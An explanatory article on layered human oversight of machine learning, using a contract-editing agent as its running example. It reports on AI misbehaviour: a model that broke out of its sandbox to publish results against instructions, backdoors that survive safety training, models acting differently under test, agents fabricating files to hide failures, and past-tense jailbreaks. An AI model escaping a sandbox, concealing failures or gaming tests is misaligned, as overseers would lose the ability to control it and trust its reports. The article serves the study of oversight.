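# Human Oversight as Layered Safeguards in the Development and Deployment of Machine Learning

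## What the layers are: human review before release, during use and after errors

Human oversight of machine learning is the work people do to catch and correct the mistakes of systems that learn from data. Because such a system learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that someone wrote, developers cannot tell from the code alone how it will act in every case. They have to look at what it does, and they and their customers do so during training, before release, while the system runs, and after something has gone wrong.

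*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when their judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Intervening can mean correcting a single output, halting a process, passing a case to someone else or retraining the whole system. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to hold the job and be trained for it. The definition covers systems in use, but developers do similar work before release. The two kinds of work belong together because users have to deal with the faults that testers miss.

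Each of these checks is a layer, which means it can stop, limit or correct a failure that the others let through. The layers include both people and software.

### One agent, from training to correction

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to put next year's prices into the customer contracts in its shared files. An agent here is a language model (a system trained to produce text) that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, without a person directing each step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silently editing or deleting files among the things agents may do. Suppose this agent occasionally overwrites a signed contract when it should save a new version beside it.

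People can first act against this fault during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, human raters judge the model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the safety rationale that consistently rewarding harmless behaviour makes it more probable. They say this assumes that raters can recognise good performance and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. A rater who notices that the agent has overwritten a signed contract can mark the output down, but this only makes such edits less likely and does not block any particular one.

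The next step is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail so that developers can fix the problem. They might give the agent a folder that holds only one copy of each contract, or plant a document containing an instruction to delete the other files in the folder. They are looking for failure modes, which are recognisable ways the system goes wrong under certain conditions. One example is "Overwrites the signed version when there is no draft in the folder". Recording this is useful because a developer can respond by retraining the model or removing its permission to overwrite.

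Someone then has to decide whether to launch the agent, and with what permissions. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection regulator, describes how two firms handle this. At CUJO AI, a network security company, a board of three senior technical managers approves deployment, while a separate steering group checks that models are robust. Mastercard scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a governance council. Low-risk projects go ahead without that review. Rating, red teaming and the launch decision make up pre-release review, in which people examine a model before launch to find the ways it fails.

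In use-time review, a person approves, corrects or overrides an agent's output or action before it takes effect. For example, the agent shows an employee a proposed edit and waits for a decision. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* describes checkpoints that apply only under stated conditions, such as low system confidence, high risk or a sensitive context. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of written specifications for coding agents and reports human approval in 36% of them, concentrated on actions that are destructive or financial, or that affect live or outside systems. It argues that the checkpoint should come at the irreversible step. The contracts agent would then be able to open a file without approval but would need approval to replace a signed one.

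Escalation means handing a case from an automatic check to a person, or from one person to someone more senior. For example, a program might check every edit against a rule that signed documents must not change, and send any breach to the legal department. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, specifies an escalation pathway by its triggers, the named people who receive the case and the time they have to respond. It lists override authority separately, as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. The separation is sensible because a clerk who receives a flagged edit can do little without the right to block it.

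Suppose the overwrite gets past everyone, and in March a customer finds the wrong terms in a contract. The company then begins post-release handling, which means finding, investigating and correcting errors after release. Staff work out which files the agent damaged and restore them from backup. Engineers may also perform a rollback, replacing the released model with an earlier version. A company can easily do one and forget the other, which would leave either the faulty agent running or the damaged contracts unrepaired. Afterward, the developers look for the cause, retrain the model, and add the case to the tests that the next version must pass.

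Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts a single output, and systemic oversight, where developers monitor the system's behaviour over many tasks and redesign or retrain it. They add a compliance layer, where people enforce legal and contractual duties.

### Preventing, stopping and limiting

Some of the six points of intervention make an error less likely, some stop an error before it does harm, and some limit the harm once it has begun. Nuclear engineers have sorted their safeguards in much the same way for decades. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quotes a 1981 version by R. J. Breen of the Electric Power Research Institute: prevent incidents from starting, detect and terminate those that do start, and protect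 the public.

| Point of intervention | Stage | Who acts | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating training outputs | Before release | Raters | Prevent |
| Red teaming | Before release | Testers | Prevent |
| Launch decision | Before release | Managers or a review board | Prevent |
| Approval of actions | During use | The employee using the agent | Stop |
| Review of flagged cases | During use | A specialist or senior colleague | Stop or limit |
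| Rollback and correction | After an error | Engineers and file owners | Limit, and prevent a repeat |

The entry for flagged cases has two answers because the reviewer's job depends on when the harm happens. The reviewer can stop the error if the automatic check holds the edit until the legal department has looked at it, but if the check lets the edit through and sends an alert, even a reviewer who opens the alert immediately can only limit the damage. How much they can limit it depends on the action. A file with a backup can be restored in minutes, whereas a contract that the agent has already emailed to a customer can't be recalled.

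### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

This arrangement follows the principle of defence in depth, which uses several protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. It began as a military strategy in which an army that could not rely on one strong line set up several to delay the attacker. Drouin and colleagues illustrate the engineering version with a ship. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much care goes into that engine, and using different types of engine reduces the risk further.

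Nuclear regulators adopted the idea early. In March 1956 the acting chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, W. F. Libby, described its essentials in a letter to Congress without using the phrase "defence in depth": recognise the possible accidents, design and operate the reactor to make them improbable, and protect the public through containment and isolation if one happens anyway. A 1957 report on major reactor accidents referred to "multiple lines of defense". In 1967 the Commission's deputy director of regulation, Clifford Beck, set out three basic lines: high-quality design, construction and operation; systems that prevent accidents; and systems that limit their consequences. International guidance later divided the scheme into five levels, which Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, says were first described in 1988. Drouin and colleagues found that the US regulator's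 own documents give slightly inconsistent definitions of the term. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nevertheless insists that the levels must be independently effective and that harm should require all of them to fail.

The best-known picture of layered safeguards comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese and each weakness to a hole. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

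The Swiss cheese model draws directly on nuclear engineering. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) traced its history in *Good and bad reasons*, partly through conversations with the people involved. In a pub in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Wreathall based the planes on defence in depth. Rob Lee contributed the cheese image in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in 2000 to simplify the model for medical readers. Critics have since complained that the model is too simple an account of accidents, but Larouzee and Le Coze defend it against that charge.

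Reason's explanation of how the holes arise is more useful for oversight than the Swiss cheese metaphor itself. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which can lie dormant for years. An employee who approves the overwriting of a contract without reading the request has made an active failure. If the approval window shows only the file's name and not the text that will be lost, its designer has created a latent condition. Reason stresses that people can find and repair latent conditions before any accident. But one latent condition can also open holes in several layers at once. If raters, testers and employees all see only the agent's own summary of its edits, a misleading summary can cause all of them to miss the same error. Engineers call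 this a common-cause failure.

Dung and Mai apply defence in depth to AI, starting from the premise that no single technique guarantees safety. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both invoke the principle when describing their approaches.

### In, on and over the loop

Much writing on oversight describes the human role by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with and without a person inside. In 2012, Human Rights Watch used the terms in an influential classification of weapons.

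A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. For example, the contracts agent proposes an edit, and an employee must approve it before anything changes. A person on the loop watches the system work and intervenes when something looks wrong. In this case, the agent edits freely while an engineer follows a log and can halt it. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its totals. This might be a manager who decides which folders the agent may enter and reads a monthly count of edits, complaints and restored files, but doesn't see edits as they happen.

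Usage varies most for "over the loop". The PDPC treats "over" and "on" as synonyms. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguishes them and describes the person over the loop as having strategic oversight without granular control. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list a "human-in-command" approach alongside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* explains "human-in-command" as shaping how people use and evaluate systems over time, which is close to the role of the person over the loop.

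A harder problem is that whether someone is in, on or out of the loop depends on which loop one means. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for controlling speed and distance. Likewise, an employee who tells the agent to update all the contracts and then goes to lunch is in the loop for the task but out of it for every edit. DiNapoli concludes that the US Defense Department should drop these terms. They are still usable if one names the decision each time, for example "in the loop for deletions" or "on the loop for price changes".

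### Counting what a layer catches

Comparing layers requires counting the errors each one stops and the acceptable outputs it blocks. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 edits, of which 50 are wrong, and an employee reviews them all and blocks 45 of the wrong ones. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a layer stops, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The miss rate is the share it lets through, here 10%. A false alarm is an acceptable output or action that a layer wrongly flags or blocks. If the employee also blocks 19 of the 950 good edits, the false alarm rate is 2%. The catch rate and the false alarm rate need to be reported together, because an employee who blocked every edit would catch every error but also stop all of the agent's useful work.

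Whether a 10% miss rate is tolerable depends on the system's safe bounds, which are stated, testable limits on what it may do and how often it may fail. For the contracts agent, these might be that it never deletes a signed document and that no more than one wrong price in 10,000 edits reaches a customer. The PDPC's guidance suggests choosing the degree of human involvement by the probability and severity of harm, and also considering reversibility. The same factors bear on how tight the bounds should be, so a wrong price in a signed contract calls for a tighter bound than one in a draft.

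Now add a second reviewer who also misses 10% of errors. The joint miss rate, the share of real errors that every layer lets through, is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed errors that the second reviewer misses too:

joint miss rate = (share A misses) × (share B misses, among those A missed)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of wrong edits. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 out of 1,000 wrong edits. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 5%, or 50 out of 1,000. If they miss exactly the same edits, together they still miss 10%, or 100 out of 1,000, and the second reviewer adds no safety.

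Adding layers widens the gap between the chance that they all fail independently and the chance that they all fail when their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Each technique looks equally reliable in both cases when tested by itself, so the company cannot tell from such tests which case it is in.

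## The case for combining human review before and after release

Layered review is useful because nobody has found a check on machine learning systems good enough to rely on alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists a weakness for each of the main safeguards. Developers can use human ratings to teach a model useful behaviour, but a model trained too hard for approval can become deceptive or flattering. They can also train a model to resist attacks, but they need examples of an attack first, and attackers keep inventing new ones. Red teams can tailor their tests to a particular system, but teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs, so a clean result does not show that the risk is low. People who approve decisions during use tend to trust the system too much, and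 some systems decide too fast for them to keep up.

Adding more safeguards at the same stage may not help. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a "backdoor", a hidden flaw that makes a language model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in its prompt. Three standard kinds of safety training, including learning from human feedback, together failed to remove it, and all three take place before release. Testers won't see the misbehavior unless they guess the trigger, but someone monitoring the model after release might notice it if a user types the trigger.

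### Why several weak checks can beat a strong one

Dung and Mai compare their ten imagined techniques, each of which fails one time in 10, with a single technique that fails one time in 100. If the ten fail independently, together they are far safer than the single technique.

Layers of review can be useful without being fully independent, which real layers are unlikely to be. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of the contracts agent's wrong edits will together catch more than one reviewer who misses 5%, as long as the second misses fewer than half of the errors that got past the first. Whether real layers meet that condition depends on how many failure modes they share.

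Supporters of layering also argue that different stages expose different errors. Suppose the agent has 1,000 faults, of which 600 would show up in a good test and 400 appear only in real use. A red team that finds 90% of the testable faults removes 540 of them. A second, equally good red team finds 90% of the remaining 60, which is 54. If the company instead pays staff to review the agent's work after launch, and they find only half of the 400 faults that appear in use, they find 200, nearly four times as many as the second red team. However, some of those 200 will have done damage before anyone finds them.

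Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about research funding. They argue that a technique that fails under different conditions from the others should often take priority over one that fails less often but tends to fail when the others do.

### Which layer should catch which failure

If different stages expose different errors, supporters of layered review should be able to predict which layer will catch which error. The table lists the predictions that follow from the layered view for six types of failure, using the contracts agent as the example. The case for layering depends on whether real reviewers catch these errors at the predicted layers.

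| Type of failure | Pre-release review | Use-time review | Post-release handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable severe harm: the agent can delete the whole contract archive | Main layer: testers know what to look for, and the harm may be permanent | Backup: a person can refuse the deletion | Weak: the first case may already be a disaster |
| Subtle change in behaviour: a new version words discounts slightly more generously | Backup: testers can compare the two versions, if they think to measure discounts | Weak: each edit looks reasonable | Main layer: the change shows across many contracts |
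| Rare input: one contract sets prices in two currencies | Weak: the test folder probably has no such contract | Main layer: the employee sees the actual case | Backup: engineers add the case to later tests |
| Changed conditions of use: the company buys a rival with differently laid-out contracts | Weak: the conditions did not exist during testing | Backup: staff who know about the change can look out for errors | Main layer: error counts rise after the change |
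| Harmful single action: the agent emails a draft to the wrong customer | Backup: developers can remove the permission to send email | Main layer: a person can stop the email | Weak: nobody can recall it |
| Slow cumulative harm: the agent rounds every price down by a few pence | Weak: tests are too short for the loss to build up | Weak: each error is too small to notice | Main layer: the accounts show the total |

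Pre-release review is the main safeguard in only one row of the table, but that row contains the worst outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they tested the models and could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. Without review before release, the developers might have learned of the danger only after someone misused a model.

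Changes in behaviour are harder to assign to review before or after release, because a tester could in principle catch them by comparing versions. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 got through testing and reached users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. Testers could have found this before release, but only by measuring those errors directly.

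The row on single actions also understates how hard the reviewer's job is. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that a minor error early in an agent's work can lead to a high-impact action later. For example, an employee may approve an email to the right customer without knowing that the agent opened last year's price list an hour earlier. Qi and colleagues therefore place checks throughout the agent's work. Filters screen what it reads, a verification step compares its plan with its constraints, permission gates control its actions, and diagnostic checks look for anomalies in the results. Logs record every stage so investigators can later trace where an error began.

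### What only release can show

Release exposes a system to far more cases than any test. Suppose the agent fails on one contract in 100,000. Testers who try it on 10,000 contracts have about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then put a million contracts through it, they should expect about ten failures.

That calculation assumes that the test contracts resemble the real ones, which is often false. Users phrase requests in ways that testers did not think of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. It also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better when they detect a test.

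OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed recent example. The company had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark's own instructions told participants to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, stood in the way. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work.

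OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session so the user can inspect it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions. OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

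The replay is weak evidence that the repair works, because OpenAI gives no catch rate and the model may not attempt the same unwanted action when someone replays a situation. The discovery is much stronger evidence for combining review before and after release, since ordinary use by a few employees exposed a fault that the tests had missed. The incident also shows the limits of handling errors afterwards. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on it. This exposure did little harm because it involved a training method, but exposing a customer's confidential contract would be more serious.

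OpenAI had already made learning from use a general principle, which it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI therefore thought it sensible to treat weaker systems with outsized caution, and it initially held back its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, which would let people learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

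The argument for learning from release assumes that people can recover from the errors a release reveals, and that the next system will be similar enough for the lessons to carry over. If a model could do irreversible harm on its first day, the lessons would come too late. OpenAI accepts this and says it may confine such models to secure settings or trusted users. The argument also calls for caution because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, which gives it a commercial reason to favor early release. The case for learning from release is therefore best read as a case for small, closely watched releases, and somebody still has to decide beforehand that a system is safe enough for one.

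### What developers have committed to

The large developers all endorse defence in depth, with different emphases. OpenAI describes stacking defences "such that all of them would need to fail" before a safety incident occurs, and cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as precedents. It trains models to follow safety values and resist attacks, and monitors them after release. It also tests these defences separately and together, which can show whether they fail on the same cases.

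The clearest description of layers in sequence comes from Anthropic (2026), whose policy page preserves a non-binding plan from October 2024 for preventing the misuse of more dangerous models. The plan had four layers, each meant to catch what got past the ones before:

- controls on who gets access, with checks on partners who need looser safeguards
- classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers as they appear
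- slower and more thorough automatic monitoring
- detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, followed by a rapid response

Software does most of this work, while people vet the partners and handle the edge cases that the software escalates. Anthropic also planned to update its classifiers with findings from its monitoring, incident response and red teams, so the later layers would improve the earlier ones.

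The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this mixture of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. For AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, it expects developers to combine code review, restricted access, monitoring and tests of what the models can do and tend to do. It also sets a goal that Anthropic's internal red-teaming, both human and automated, should find more potential jailbreaks than all the outsiders rewarded for reporting flaws through its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic has since applied the layered principle to cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, but it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers and holds that its model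 Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail.

In a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, which Dung and Mai discuss, Google DeepMind invokes defence in depth specifically against misuse. The company's Frontier Safety Framework also covers models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds so that staff can respond before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

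The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a broader view of defence in depth than the companies do. It includes organisational and societal measures, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. These measures could still work if every safeguard on the model failed. The report adds that layering helps less with systemic risks than with accidents and misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, connects the stages more closely. It treats tests before release as a way to set the conditions of release and guide later improvements to the safeguards, as well as to decide whether to launch.

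Developers' safety documents show that they accept the argument for combining review before and after release, but they are poor evidence that the layers work. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow them. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public targets rather than hard commitments. Without a stated limit on how often a system may fail, outsiders cannot tell whether its layers are good enough.

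### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as some AI in regulated products. Providers must test these systems before putting them on the market, and three further articles cover their use after release. The contracts agent would probably fall outside all these requirements, since updating prices is not a listed high-risk use.

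Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. This rule makes a second human check a legal requirement, but the two people may still make the same mistakes.

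Article 72 requires post-market monitoring. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring corresponds to the table's rows on changed conditions and slow cumulative harm, which testing a system once cannot rule out.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also investigate and take corrective action, but they may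 not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until they have informed the authorities. Retraining a faulty model, for example, could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Articles 14, 72 and 73 all concern high-risk systems, so they follow the same timetable.

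Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, developers of the most advanced ones should evaluate them and report serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025. California's SB 53 also requires incident reporting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is too early to assess in detail how such laws affect risk.

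## The case against relying on human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes that a competent person with the right information and the power to stop a system can catch its mistakes. Critics of human oversight doubt this, arguing that working beside a capable machine weakens the abilities a reviewer needs, and that a weak reviewer can do more harm than good if everyone else trusts the review.

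### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic version of the argument, about industrial control rooms. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer cannot automate, which are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

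Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and have to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may have become inexperienced again. They also take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

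Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. With the contracts agent, an employee who spent ten years writing price clauses may see at once that a discount is wrong, while someone hired after the agent arrived may not.

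Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control.

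Even a fully alert operator would struggle to check the decisions of a computer that a company installed because it decides faster and better than a person. Operators cannot redo the computer's work in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The most successful systems may also need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice, and that expense is hard to justify when the system rarely fails.

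These problems affect some layers more than others. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Red teams and incident investigators usually have time, and so does an employee who can hold a contract edit until the afternoon. Fading knowledge and attention remain a problem for anyone who approves routine edits all day.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to the engineers who try to manage human error. These engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, yet few of their usual solutions would work without it. In Bainbridge's example, designers train operators to follow written procedures, then count on them to fill the gaps because the procedures cannot cover every situation. An employee's willingness to depart from routine can make their reviews inconsistent, but it may also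 help them spot a contract that nobody planned for.

### Overseeing an agent while using it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse, partly because the same person both uses the agent and oversees it. An employee who wants the contracts finished by Friday must also check that every edit is safe. To do this properly, they must judge each step as an expert would, remember the plan and the agent's earlier actions, and foresee the consequences.

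The agent also generates reasoning, plans, instructions to its tools and messages between its components, far more than its user can read and often faster than anyone can follow. Some apparently simple questions, such as why it changed its plan, may be impossible to answer in practice.

Users who have to approve too many routine actions stop looking closely at them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this more dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Developers who take these shortcuts save time, but they miss actions that were not in the plan and faults that the tests do not cover.

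Users get less practice at the work itself, and beginners may never learn it well enough to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of their evidence is indirect. For example, they cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing with help is a different task from checking an agent's work. They also cite a more relevant observational study on the loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

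### How poor approvals can become training data

Careless approval may also make the next version of the agent harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop:

1. The agent produces more than its user can examine.
2. The user tires and begins to approve actions because the explanations sound fluent.
3. The developer counts these approvals as successes.
4. Training on them makes the agent more likely to produce whatever won quick approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
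5. These outputs are easier to skim, so the user examines them even less.

Suppose the contracts agent sometimes reports "All 40 contracts updated" and sometimes lists three contracts whose discount clauses it could not interpret. Reviewers approve the first report in seconds, but they take ten minutes to read the second and often reject it. If the developer rewards the agent for approved reports, training will favour the first kind, even though nobody wanted the agent to hide its uncertainty.

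The loop could become more dangerous if agents learned which failures people overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. An agent that could predict which files its user never opens could hide its failures in those files.

Mitchell and colleagues give evidence for several steps in this loop, but they do not show a deployed product going through all of them. The third step is the easiest to prevent, because a developer can leave user approvals out of the training data or check them against an independent measure of quality. Developers are also moving towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models, but it would also reduce the damage that tired users can do through training.

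### Will people, tools or better models solve the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because the tasks differ. A search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as a longer plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up, and point to a growing number of users who report trouble staying attentive. Those reports show a current difficulty but not whether it will last.

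A second objection is that better explanations and activity logs would help. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and propose several such tools. However, an explanation can be wrong, and a tired user may not read it carefully. Users who see the agent's answer before forming their own view are also more likely to agree with it. Better software alone cannot fix an overlong shift or a reviewer's lack of understanding of contracts.

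Others expect oversight to become unnecessary as developers get better at making models do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that training on human preferences will be enough to achieve this, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. They therefore want developers and employers to keep oversight and support reviewers better.

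### How a reviewer can make a flawed system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that the policies expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, he points out that the people overseeing Gmail's spam protection algorithm have many cases and little time, and may not be good at judging whether to ban an account.

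The second flaw follows from the first. Suppose a government agency wants to use a risk score that critics consider biased, and a rule requires an official to make the final decision. The agency assigns an official and starts using the score. If the official rarely overrules it, most of the biased decisions still go through, but the agency can answer its critics by saying that a human decides. Green argues that oversight policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms and create a false sense of security.

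An agency can also avoid rules that restrict only "solely automated" decisions by adding a person who does very little. Green argues that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, not simply remove that person.

Research on accountability is often just as vague about what reviewers do. *LAAF* reviewed 122 studies and found that they often mention human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. It also found no shared measures of accountability. While technical researchers measure models' errors, governance researchers do not measure how well oversight works. An organisation can therefore promise human oversight with no agreed way to check it.

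False assurance can also mislead the organisation. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but cannot in practice judge independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or a reason to object. Managers may still take the signed reviews as proof of control, and discover only during a serious failure that nobody knows how to challenge or stop the system.

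Approval records alone cannot show how many errors reviewers miss. If an employee reviews 1,000 edits and blocks 10, all of them wrong, the log looks the same whether those were the only wrong edits or there were 50 and the employee caught only 20% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci write that a high approval rate may mean either that the system is good or that the review is ceremonial. They also describe how people can come to trust a system more than the evidence justifies, because each satisfactory result encourages them to rely on it a little more, while severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust. Their article synthesizes other research and does not estimate how common it is for oversight to exist in name only.

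### The moral crumple zone

When a system that relies on a human reviewer fails, the reviewer may take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

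Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers fixing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained away. Misled by a water reading, the operators thought there was too much water and turned off the backup pumps. Early newspaper reports mainly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room and that managers had known about the clogging for weeks.

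The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how safety rules can place blame on the operator. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the crew failed to recover from a stall, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the controls. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so an accident caused by the handover itself counts as the pilot's failure.

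Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes. Elish's article covers public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not examine legal liability.

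Misplaced blame is unfair to the operator and weakens the handling of problems after release. Suppose the company dismisses an employee for approving an agent's deletion of a signed contract, but keeps the approval window that hid the text to be deleted. The next employee won't be able to see what they are approving either.

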